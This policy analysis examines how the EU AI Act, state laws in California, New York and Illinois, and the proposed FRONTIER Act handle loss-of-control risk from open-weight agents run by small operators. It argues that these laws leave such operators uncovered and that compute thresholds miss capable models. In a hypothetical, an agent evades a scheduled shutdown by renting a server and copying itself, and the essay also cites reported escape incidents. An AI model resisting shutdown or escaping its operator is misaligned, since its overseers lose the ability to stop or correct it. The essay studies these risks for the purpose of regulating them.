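# Loss-of-control risks that frontier AI regulation does not reach

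## The chain from model developer to agent operator, and what loss of control means

Frontier AI regulation consists of government rules for the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle a wide variety of tasks. The European Union and California, among others, have such rules. These rules address unlikely but very large harms, such as attacks with biological weapons, major cyberattacks and the loss of human control over an AI system. They place most duties on the companies that train the models.

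Some developers publish their models for anyone to download, so the company that trains a model is not always the one that runs it. A person with rented servers can alter a downloaded model, connect it to tools and let it work alone as an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal over many steps with little human oversight. If the operator lost control of that agent, rules written for the trainer might not have required anyone to prevent it. Whether they did would depend on what counts as loss of control, and on who, between training and operation, could have noticed the problem or stopped it.

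### Loss of control

Researchers and legislators use "loss of control" in different ways. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) reviewed the literature in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, and found no agreed meaning. Usage in other industries was little help, since the phrase can describe an aircraft leaving its intended flight path in aviation and unauthorised access to personal data in cybersecurity. They therefore concentrated on two definitions from large consultations, one scientific and one legal.

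The scientific definition comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which more than 100 independent experts helped to produce. It describes scenarios in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and people could regain control only at extreme cost, or not at all. The legal definition is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which sets out how developers of the most capable models can meet their duties under the EU AI Act. It defines the risk as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Companies may follow the Code, which is not itself a statute, or demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025).

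These definitions differ in how serious a loss of control must be. A failed shutdown could meet the Code's description even if engineers regained control the next morning, whereas Bengio and colleagues require that recovery be at least extremely costly. The definitions also differ over whose control matters. If an agent's operator cannot halt it but the firm that rents out the server can, the agent is not yet outside *anyone's* control. California's Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's online archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), is more specific. One of its catastrophic risks is a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user" in an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

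The mention of the user matters because control always belongs to somebody. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) argues that one group can be in control while another has lost it, and that people can lose control at a low level but keep it at a higher one. The developer of a published model never controls the copies, so the people who could lose control of them are usually those who run them.

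Here, loss of control means that an AI system acts outside the control of the people responsible for it and they cannot readily stop or correct it. This definition is broader than that of Bengio and colleagues, and some specialists would object to it. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the narrower definition because it confines emergency planning to catastrophic cases. The broader definition makes more sense for a duty of prevention, since a duty that began only once recovery had become nearly impossible would begin too late. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) notes that a chatbot that gets around one of its own guardrails is technically a loss-of-control event, but a definition that broad would be of little use to a regulator.

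Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control events by severity and persistence. They use "deviation" for events that cause some harm but are fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control for great damage that is difficult but possible to contain, and "strict" loss of control for permanent outcomes such as human extinction. Most plausible accidents with a small operator's agent would begin as deviations. Whether they became more serious would depend largely on what the agent could access and how quickly someone noticed.

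The definition also excludes what Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, in which a society hands so many decisions to AI systems that people gradually lose influence over them. That may be a serious problem, but there is no particular agent to switch off or operator who failed to do so.

### How misuse differs

In misuse, a person directs the harm. Bengio and colleagues define malicious use as intentionally using something, such as an AI system, to cause harm, and they classify loss of control separately, under malfunctions. A fraudster whose agent sends out fake invoices could stop it at any time but doesn't want to, whereas when control is lost, the people responsible would stop the system if they could. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) makes the same distinction. It covers "unintentional" loss of control, where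 the word refers to what humans intended rather than to anything in the AI system.

Some cases involve both misuse and loss of control. A person might instruct an AI system to escape human control, either from malice or from a belief that people should have less control over such systems. Bengio and colleagues mention both motives and say it is very uncertain how common they are. In prompt injection, an attacker misuses an agent by hiding instructions in a web page or database that the agent will read. The instructions make the agent act against its user, and its operator loses control of it.

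Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for loss of control: the system must have the capabilities to undermine control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the opportunity. If researchers instruct a model to break into a network and it succeeds, they learn something about its capabilities but much less about its propensities, because a human supplied the goal. Much of the evidence on modified and published models is of this sort. It supports claims about capability but leaves open whether the models have a propensity to undermine control.

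### From training to operation

The chain starts with the developer, who pre-trains a model on enormous amounts of text and other data. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. The developer then improves the model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset.

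At this point the developer can keep the weights private and sell access over the internet, or it can publish them. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and change. Publishing weights lets researchers inspect the model, hospitals run it without sending patient data elsewhere, and people without a large budget adapt it to languages that big companies neglect. But once people have downloaded the weights, nobody can recall the copies.

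The downstream developer comes next in the chain, and modifies or builds on a model that someone else trained. This is usually done by fine-tuning, which produces a derivative of the original model and can weaken its safeguards. A developer can also produce a capable model by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher" so that the student acquires similar abilities. Bengio and colleagues report that some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a state-of-the-art system. Since distillation needs only the teacher's outputs, it can spread abilities from models whose weights never left the original developer's servers.

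A model by itself does nothing between requests. To turn it into an agent, somebody has to build an agent scaffold, which is software that feeds the model its own results, prompts it for the next step, stores information for later steps, and connects it to tools. Stix and colleagues separate an agent's affordances (the resources through which it can affect the world) from its permissions (the actions it has authority to take). For example, an email account is an affordance, and authority to send messages without asking first is a permission. The scaffold's builder sets the defaults for both, and the deployer (the person or organisation that puts the agent to use) makes the final choice.

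Two kinds of supplier support this chain. Model hosts store model files for download or run models for customers, and computing providers rent out the machines. The table shows each actor's usual position when the model is open-weight.

| Actor | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Original developer | Its own training and test results; very little about copies after release | The release, beforehand; nothing that others have already downloaded |
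| Downstream developer | Its own changes and tests | Publication or use of its own version |
| Scaffold builder | The tools and defaults it supplies; live activity only if the software reports back | Unsafe defaults, and faults it can correct by an update that users install |
| Deployer | Logs, accounts and the agent's effects on its own business | Permissions, passwords and the running program, wherever it still has access |
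| Model host storing files | Uploads, descriptions and download counts | Further downloads from its own site |
| Model host running models | Customers' requests and the model's outputs | Single requests or a whole account |
| Computing provider | The customer, the machines rented, the hours and the volume of traffic | The rented machines |

The developer of a closed model usually also hosts it, and so holds many of these powers together. It can watch requests as they arrive, block an account, or correct a fault for every user at once. Publishing the weights divides these powers among different parties. Bengio and colleagues point out that developers of open-weight models cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt a correction, and that downstream developers inherit a model's flaws, including any ability to get around monitoring. Developers can put identifying marks in the weights to help trace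 copies, but making the marks survive later modification is still an unsolved problem. A platform such as Hugging Face can delete a model's files, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can post it elsewhere.

The deployer has the best view of the agent and the most direct means of stopping it. It can log the agent's actions, restrict what it may touch (sandboxing), require human approval, or shut the system down. None of these measures is foolproof. An agent that has to act on the outside world cannot work in a sealed environment, and Bengio and colleagues note that human supervisors tend to trust automated systems more than they should. A deployer may also have no specialist staff. The developer may know far more about the model's dangerous tendencies, but after release it can see almost nothing of what the copies are doing.

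### Training compute

Several laws sort models by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that went into training them. A common approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of one. For each token, the model multiplies every active parameter by some value and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes roughly four more operations per parameter. The count covers only active parameters because many models use only some of their parameters for any given token. The approximation leaves out a few smaller training computations and all the computing done when people later use the model.

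### A hypothetical company

In this hypothetical example, a company with ten employees downloads an open-weight model with 200 billion active parameters, which its developer trained on 25 trillion tokens. By the formula, training took 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2.5 × 10^13) = 3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26. The company fine-tunes the model on 30 million tokens of its own correspondence and records. It then connects the model to email, a command line and a payment account, and leaves it running on rented servers.

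The fine-tuning takes 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^7) = 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP, a little over one millionth of the compute used for the original training. A machine that sustained 10^15 operations a second would finish it in ten hours but would need about 950 years to train the model from scratch.

If the agent pays a supplier twice one night, and an employee halts it in the morning and asks for the money back, that is only an error. If an employee instructs the agent to defraud suppliers, that is misuse, but the agent is still under control. Now suppose the company has told the agent to keep its ordering system available at all times, and then schedules a shutdown. The agent uses the payment account to rent another server, the email account to confirm the registration, and the command line to copy itself there. The staff end the program they know about, but the copy keeps running. This is loss of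 control, because nobody intended it and the people responsible cannot readily stop it.

Evidence on how realistic the last version is remains mixed. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models could not reliably complete key steps of copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks required for access to cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, however, a model copied to new servers the code and weights that researchers had presented as its own. Those findings concern models from 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about what a newer model could do.

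The company here is the downstream developer, the scaffold builder and the deployer. It could have withheld the payment account or required approval for purchases. The original developer could have tested for this behaviour before publishing the weights, and the provider of the second server could switch off the copy if told which machine it was on. Yet the rules concentrate on very few actors. The safety chapter of the EU's Code was drafted on the assumption that only about 5 to 15 providers would owe the duties for the most capable models, according to a statement from its drafters in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. California's Senate Bill 53 counts a user's loss of control as a catastrophic risk if the harm is large enough, but places its safety duties on the developers of frontier models and not on the user.

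## Which developers and models the laws cover

The main legal duties on catastrophic AI risk in Europe and the United States come from the EU AI Act, state laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a bill before Congress called the FRONTIER Act. Each regime first classifies the model, then places duties on the company that trained it. The US rules also sort those companies by revenue or spending and reserve the heaviest duties for the largest. Classification depends mostly on training compute, so a company can usually tell from its own records whether a law applies. Coverage depends little on what tools the model later receives or who runs it.

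| Regime | Status in December 2026 | Which models trigger duties | Tiers of developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | General-purpose models with systemic risk: presumed above 10^25 FLOP, or by Commission decision | One tier, whatever the provider's size |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Above 10^26 operations | Frontier; large (annual revenue above $500 million) |
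| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | Above 10^26 operations, with some development, deployment or operation in New York | Frontier; large (annual revenue above $500 million) |
| Illinois SB 315 | Legislature passed it in 2026 | Similar to the California and New York laws | Adds third-party audits |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Bill in the House | Above 10^26 operations | Frontier; large (above $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending over 36 months); very large (above $5 billion and at least $10 billion) |

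### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the "provider", the company that develops a model, or pays someone else to develop it, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 51, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. These are hard to measure directly, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. Article 52 requires the provider to notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks of the model reaching high-impact capabilities or of learning that it will. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument.

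The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as carrying systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the model's size, training data, benchmark results, reach among businesses, autonomy and the tools it can use. Autonomy and tool use are the closest the Act's criteria for systemic risk come to covering agents. But designation places the duties on the model's provider. If a small firm built an unusually dangerous agent from a modest open-weight model, the Commission could designate the model, but the company that published it would normally have to do the risk assessment.

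Article 53 applies to providers of all general-purpose models. They must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 54 requires providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there. Open-source models escape some of these requirements, but not if they carry systemic risk. In that case Article 55 adds further duties on every provider, large or small:

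- evaluate the model, including through adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave);
- assess and mitigate systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware with adequate cybersecurity.

Articles 51 to 55 cover loss of control without naming it, through the broad definition of systemic risk, which includes serious effects on public health, safety and society that can spread through the chain of companies using a model. A recital in the Act's explanatory, non-binding preamble mentions problems of control and models that copy themselves. The Code of Practice names loss of control as a risk its signatories must always assess.

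Article 55 requires providers to consider risks from a model's use as well as its development, so a provider's assessment should cover the possibility that a customer loses control of an agent. Incident reporting is narrower because the Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. An agent's escape from its operator would not meet the definition if it caused no such harm.

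The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. All these powers apply to the provider, so a recall would not affect copies that others already hold.

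### California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum, a technology policy organisation, describes it in its explainer *California's SB 53* as the first state statute aimed specifically at frontier AI safety. Under the definitions reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, a "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained or begun to train a frontier model. A frontier developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

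All frontier developers must publish a transparency report when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large developers must also publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The law protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and the state can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

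The statute covers loss of control in two places, under different conditions. A large developer's framework must address it as a catastrophic risk, which requires harm on the scale of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes "death or bodily injury", so a model that copied itself out of a laboratory and hurt nobody would not qualify. The developer might still have to report it under another heading, for example if the model had deceived the developer to get around its monitoring.

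SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have dealt with loss of control more directly by requiring developers to build in a way to shut a covered model down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum lists this requirement among the provisions legislators left out of SB 53. Critics had called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they manage loss-of-control risk, but not to keep a means of stopping the model.

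Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, then signed a heavily amended, less strict version on 27 March 2026. The amendments replaced a compute-spending threshold with California's revenue test and deleted a clause on distilled models. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

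New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state. It exempts accredited universities doing academic research. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee the law.

New York also treats loss of control as reportable only when it causes death or bodily injury. Its definition of catastrophic risk may be slightly narrower than California's. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Wiley, a law firm, 2026) quotes a condition that the model evade control in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". This is circular because the definition uses the term it defines. Morrison Foerster, another law firm, describes the two states' definitions as the same,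 so the extra words may make little practical difference.

Illinois's SB 315 closely resembles these laws. In June 2026, the law firm DLA Piper reported in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that Governor JB Pritzker was expected to sign it soon and that it was the only one of the three to require third-party audits. Audits would let outsiders check whether a developer's safeguards match its promises, but they would not extend the law to more developers.

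### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four other members from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill came out of a much longer discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee frontier developers, and would displace much existing state regulation of AI.

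The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws but classifies developers differently. A laboratory that earned $100 million and spent $2 billion on AI over three years would count as a large developer under the federal bill but not in California, while a company with $600 million in annual revenue that spent $900 million on AI over three years would count as one only in California.

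Each tier adds duties to those below it. Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. Large developers would also publish and follow a framework, undergo an annual compliance audit, register with the Commerce Department and send it regular summaries of the risks from their internal use of models. Very large developers would also hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their safeguards are adequate, with a report at least every six months.

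The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk from "a frontier developer's development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model". Under this definition, a company that is not a frontier developer cannot create a catastrophic risk by its own conduct, however dangerous its agent. Its conduct can only be part of a risk that a frontier developer created.

The bill defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify, copy or combine with other software, which covers publishing open weights. If a developer published a frontier model and it was foreseeable that a copy might escape a user's control with catastrophic results, the developer would have to consider that risk before release. The bill makes an exception for harm to which the model did not materially contribute. The user whose agent escaped would have no corresponding duty.

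The bill is broader than the state laws on incident reporting. It lists "loss of control of such model" as a critical safety incident even if no one is hurt, although it does not define the phrase. A frontier developer would have 72 hours to report once it had good reason to believe that an incident had occurred with one of its models. Members of the public could also submit reports, so an operator that lost control of a frontier model could voluntarily tell the government.

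#### Thresholds that only go up

The Under Secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. The bill would require the Under Secretary to choose levels that capture the models and developers presenting catastrophic risk, taking into account advances in algorithmic efficiency and hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the compute threshold, but any reduction would need a new Act of Congress.

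Other regimes leave more room to change which developers and models they cover. The European Commission can amend its threshold in response to the same kinds of technical change, and can designate individual models in the meantime. In California, the Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that an earlier draft would have let the state's Attorney General change the definitions by regulation.

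#### Emergency orders

Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier developer's development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model if it presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding of danger. Violations could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

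An order would cover some models held by people it does not bind. It would apply to versions that anyone made by fine-tuning the named model or merging it with another, and to later models trained substantially on its outputs. But the bill binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts in concert with them. If the Secretary suspended deployment of an open-weight model, the developer would have to stop distributing it and its own fine-tuned versions. Someone who had already downloaded a copy and had no dealings with the developer would not be bound, even though the order applied to that copy. A court might resolve this mismatch, but the Secretary's underlying power extends only to the activities of frontier developers.

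#### State laws that would survive

Section 9 would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names the California, New York and Illinois laws as Section 9's targets. States could still regulate how deployers and users put AI systems to use, enforce general laws such as fraud and privacy laws, protect minors, and set rules for their own agencies.

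This leaves states free to act on much of the chain that the federal duties omit. But the boundary is uncertain because the bill defines "artificial intelligence developer" broadly here, as any entity that builds, trains or owns a model for its own use or anyone else's, unless the entity is solely a deployer. The definition has no compute threshold. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) raises the question of whether the protections for state privacy and civil rights law would hold if courts read "developer" broadly.

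#### Status in December 2026

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where it was still pending in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and thought a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The November elections gave Democrats majorities in both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) put the House margin at 259 to 173 or more.

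Trahan is now rewriting the bill. On 19 November she released an outline under which federal law would set a minimum and more protective state laws would survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, and that the new version would expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. None of these reported changes would place duties on companies that modify or run another developer's model. The version introduced in July will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it.

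### The case for a narrow scope

The sponsors chose this scope deliberately. Representative Scott Franklin, a Republican co-sponsor, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and concentrates on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). If only a few companies can build the most capable models, regulators can supervise them closely without examining thousands of others. The drafters of the EU's Code made a similar assumption when they planned for 5 to 15 providers.

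In a release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, Representative Erin Houchin, another Republican co-sponsor, pointed to an advanced system that had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never meant to touch. This failure of control happened at a developer, where the bill's duties apply. One incident does not show how often such failures happen elsewhere, particularly since small operators have no duty to disclose them.

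The sponsors also want certainty. Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road". A company knows how much compute it used and how much money it earned, whereas a legal test for a dangerous agent would require judgement and probably litigation. In June, Obernolte and Trahan had argued in Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* that the country needs a single framework because AI risks do not stop at state lines. Their argument supports one set of national rules but does not settle which companies those rules should cover.

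Industry's main argument is cost. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a December panel that inconsistent state requirements burden smaller businesses most and could lead some services to leave certain states (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). CCIA's chief economist has estimated that overriding state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal budget by 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast notes that this estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. It also covers the value of preemption, so it doesn't measure what it would cost to include more companies in a safety law.

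Cost is a good reason to exempt a ten-person firm from publishing a safety framework or paying for annual audits, but a much weaker reason to exempt it from reporting an agent it can no longer stop. The FRONTIER Act has no such lighter reporting duty for operators. Saxena wrote that companies that only use other firms' AI tools would carry "the lightest requirements", but the text introduced in July places no requirements on them.

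### The example company under each regime

The hypothetical ten-person company runs an agent on its own fine-tuned copy of a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

The model is above the EU threshold. If its original developer put it on the EU market, that developer must notify the Commission and meet the duties in Articles 53 and 55, including an assessment of systemic risks. The company has no duties under those articles. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only by using more than a third of the original training compute, and the company used about a millionth. Article 53 does require the original developer to explain the model's capabilities and limitations to companies, like this one, that build it into their own systems. Other parts of the Act place some duties on deployers, mostly depending on what they use the system for.

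In the United States, neither the company nor the original developer would have duties for this model under the California law, the New York law or the FRONTIER Act, because 3 × 10^25 is below the 10^26 threshold. The same is probably true in Illinois, because its law closely follows the others. The original developer might be a frontier developer because of a larger model, but its transparency and incident-reporting duties apply to frontier models and would not cover this one.

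Suppose the company had chosen a larger model, with 500 billion active parameters and trained on 100 trillion tokens. Training it took 6 × (5 × 10^11) × 10^14 = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which is above every threshold. Suppose the original developer has $1 billion in annual revenue and has spent $4 billion on AI over three years.

| Regime | Original developer's main duties | Company's duties |
|---|---|---|
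| EU AI Act, Articles 51 to 55 | Notify the Commission; document and evaluate the model; assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | None |
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report; report incidents within 15 days | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California, with 72 hours to report incidents; file a disclosure statement | None |
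| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, with third-party audits | Probably none |
| FRONTIER Act, if Congress passed it as introduced | Publish and follow a framework; publish a transparency report; undergo annual audits; register; report incidents within 72 hours | None |

The company's column is empty because it did not train the model. California counts later fine-tuning towards a model's total compute, but a person is a frontier developer only if they have used, or intend to use, the threshold amount. The company used only 9 × 10^19 FLOP.

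Suppose the agent built on this larger model then avoids a scheduled shutdown by copying itself to a server it has rented, and nobody is hurt. The original developer would not have to report this as a loss of control in California or New York, where the reporting duty depends on death or bodily injury. In the EU it would have to report only if the escape led to serious harm listed in the Act. The FRONTIER Act would require it to report the loss of control, but only after learning about it, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see what happens on the company's server. The company would know but would have no duty to tell anyone. Neither the Commission's powers over providers nor the Secretary's emergency orders would offer an obvious way to make the company find the copy and shut it down.

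As introduced, the FRONTIER Act could also limit how a state regulates the company. Because the company fine-tuned the model for its own use, it has arguably trained a model and is no longer "solely a deployer". That would make it an AI developer for the purposes of preemption, and a state could then be unable to make it disclose its catastrophic-risk testing or submit to an audit. A state rule that required anyone operating an agent to report a loss of control might survive as a regulation of use, or might be preempted as a reporting duty on a developer. If the company had run the model unmodified, the state would have a stronger claim to regulate it, because the company would be less clearly a developer. Under the floor that Trahan proposed in November, a more protective state law would survive whether or not the company had modified the model.

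## Training compute as a trigger, and the capable models below it

The European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten, and the example company's first model fell between them. How much that matters depends on how well training compute predicts what a model can do. Legislators had sound practical reasons for relying on compute, but developers have several ways to get a capable model with less of it.

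### Why legislators chose training compute

A company needs to know whether a law applies to a model before building it, when no one can yet test how dangerous the model is. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute is the most suitable measure for this purpose. A developer can estimate it before training and calculate it easily afterwards. It tracks the cost of training, so a threshold spares small developers. The firm that supplies the chips can check it without seeing the developer's trade secrets. Heim and Koessler calculate that an Nvidia A100, an AI chip capable of 3.12 × 10^14 operations (FLOP) a second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. A developer would need more than 4,000 of these chips to reach 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, and more than 41,000 to reach 10^26.

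The connection with capability comes from scaling laws, which describe how a model improves as its developer adds parameters and data. Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney (2025), in *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*, give a widely used form:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Loss measures how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, while A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to experiments. E is the loss that would remain however large the model became. Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so more compute allows more parameters, more data or both. Loss falls predictably as compute grows, but each further increase reduces it by less.

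Capabilities don't improve as steadily as loss does. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues describe tasks on which models barely improve as they grow and then improve abruptly, and others on which progress stalls while the loss keeps falling. A regulator who knows a model's training compute therefore has a fair idea of its general ability, but can't tell from that number whether the model could rent a server without its operator's knowledge, how inclined it is to undermine control, or what opportunities its operator will give it to do so.

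Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude proxy for risk and defend the threshold only as an initial filter. They want it to show regulators which models might cause large-scale harm and to make companies invest in understanding those risks. Capability tests and risk assessments should then determine which safeguards a model needs, and a developer should be able to remove precautions that prove unnecessary. The EU rules mostly follow this pattern, because the results of a provider's tests and risk assessment determine what the provider has to do next.

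The computer scientist Sara Hooker had argued earlier in 2024 that training compute is a poor guide to risk and that any fixed threshold could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the limited role that thresholds play in existing rules. Their reply is convincing for harmless models that a threshold catches, because those models can pass the later tests. It is much weaker for dangerous models that a threshold misses, because nobody has to run the later tests on them. Heim and Koessler rely partly on other kinds of regulation to cover those models, but in the United States the example company had no duties under any of the frontier laws, whichever model it chose.

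### Better algorithms

Researchers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with fewer operations. Ellis-Mohr and colleagues estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of roughly two to six each year. But the compute developers use to train frontier models has grown by a factor of four to five each year, so the most capable models have stayed well above the thresholds even as it has become easier to train a model of a given ability below them.

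If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of f each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is:

years = 1 / log10(f)

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a capability that required 10^26 FLOP will require 10^25 after about 2.1 years. The same drop takes about 1.3 years at a factor of 6 and about 3.3 years at a factor of 2.

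The American threshold is old enough for efficiency gains to matter. President Biden set it at 10^26 FLOP in Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state legislators and the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act kept the number. Three years after Biden's order, a capability that had needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.3 × 10^25 if efficiency doubled each year, 3.7 × 10^24 if it tripled, and 4.6 × 10^23 if it improved sixfold. These results span a factor of 27, so no single one is a reliable forecast. The rates also describe general performance, and particular abilities can appear abruptly, so they are only a loose guide to when a dangerous ability becomes achievable with less compute.

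Large developers benefit from the same efficiency improvements and have more compute, so they will usually reach a new capability first. If efficiency triples each year, regulators would have about two years to study that capability before a developer with a tenth of the compute could match it. This is probably the best argument for leaving small developers alone, and Heim and Koessler similarly expect efficiency gains to weaken the threshold gradually. But this advance warning is useful only if someone can act on it, and the FRONTIER Act would not let the Under Secretary lower the federal threshold in response.

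### Open-weight models against the thresholds

Some developers of open-weight models publish enough detail for anyone to estimate the training compute from the active parameters and training tokens.

| Model and developer | Release | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated compute (FLOP) | EU line, 10^25 | US line, 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | July 2024 | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | Above | Below |
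| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | December 2024 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | Below | Below |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI) | July 2025 | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 | Below | Below |

DeepSeek reported that V3 outscored Llama 3.1 405B on most of the benchmarks the company ran. V3 came out five months later and used less than a tenth of the training compute. It has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, which accounts for much of the saving. The comparison is the developer's own and covers ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous capabilities. The EU presumes that Llama 3.1 405B carries systemic risk but does not presume this of V3, despite V3's higher scores.

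These estimates leave out the reinforcement learning and some of the data generation that developers do around the main training run, so an official count could be higher. The models are also old for this field, and their successors may have used much more compute. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 FLOP in the following months.

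That prospect has led to pressure to raise the EU's threshold. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had already reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, also supported a revision. An internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the priorities for 2026, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). As of April the Commission had not committed to a change.

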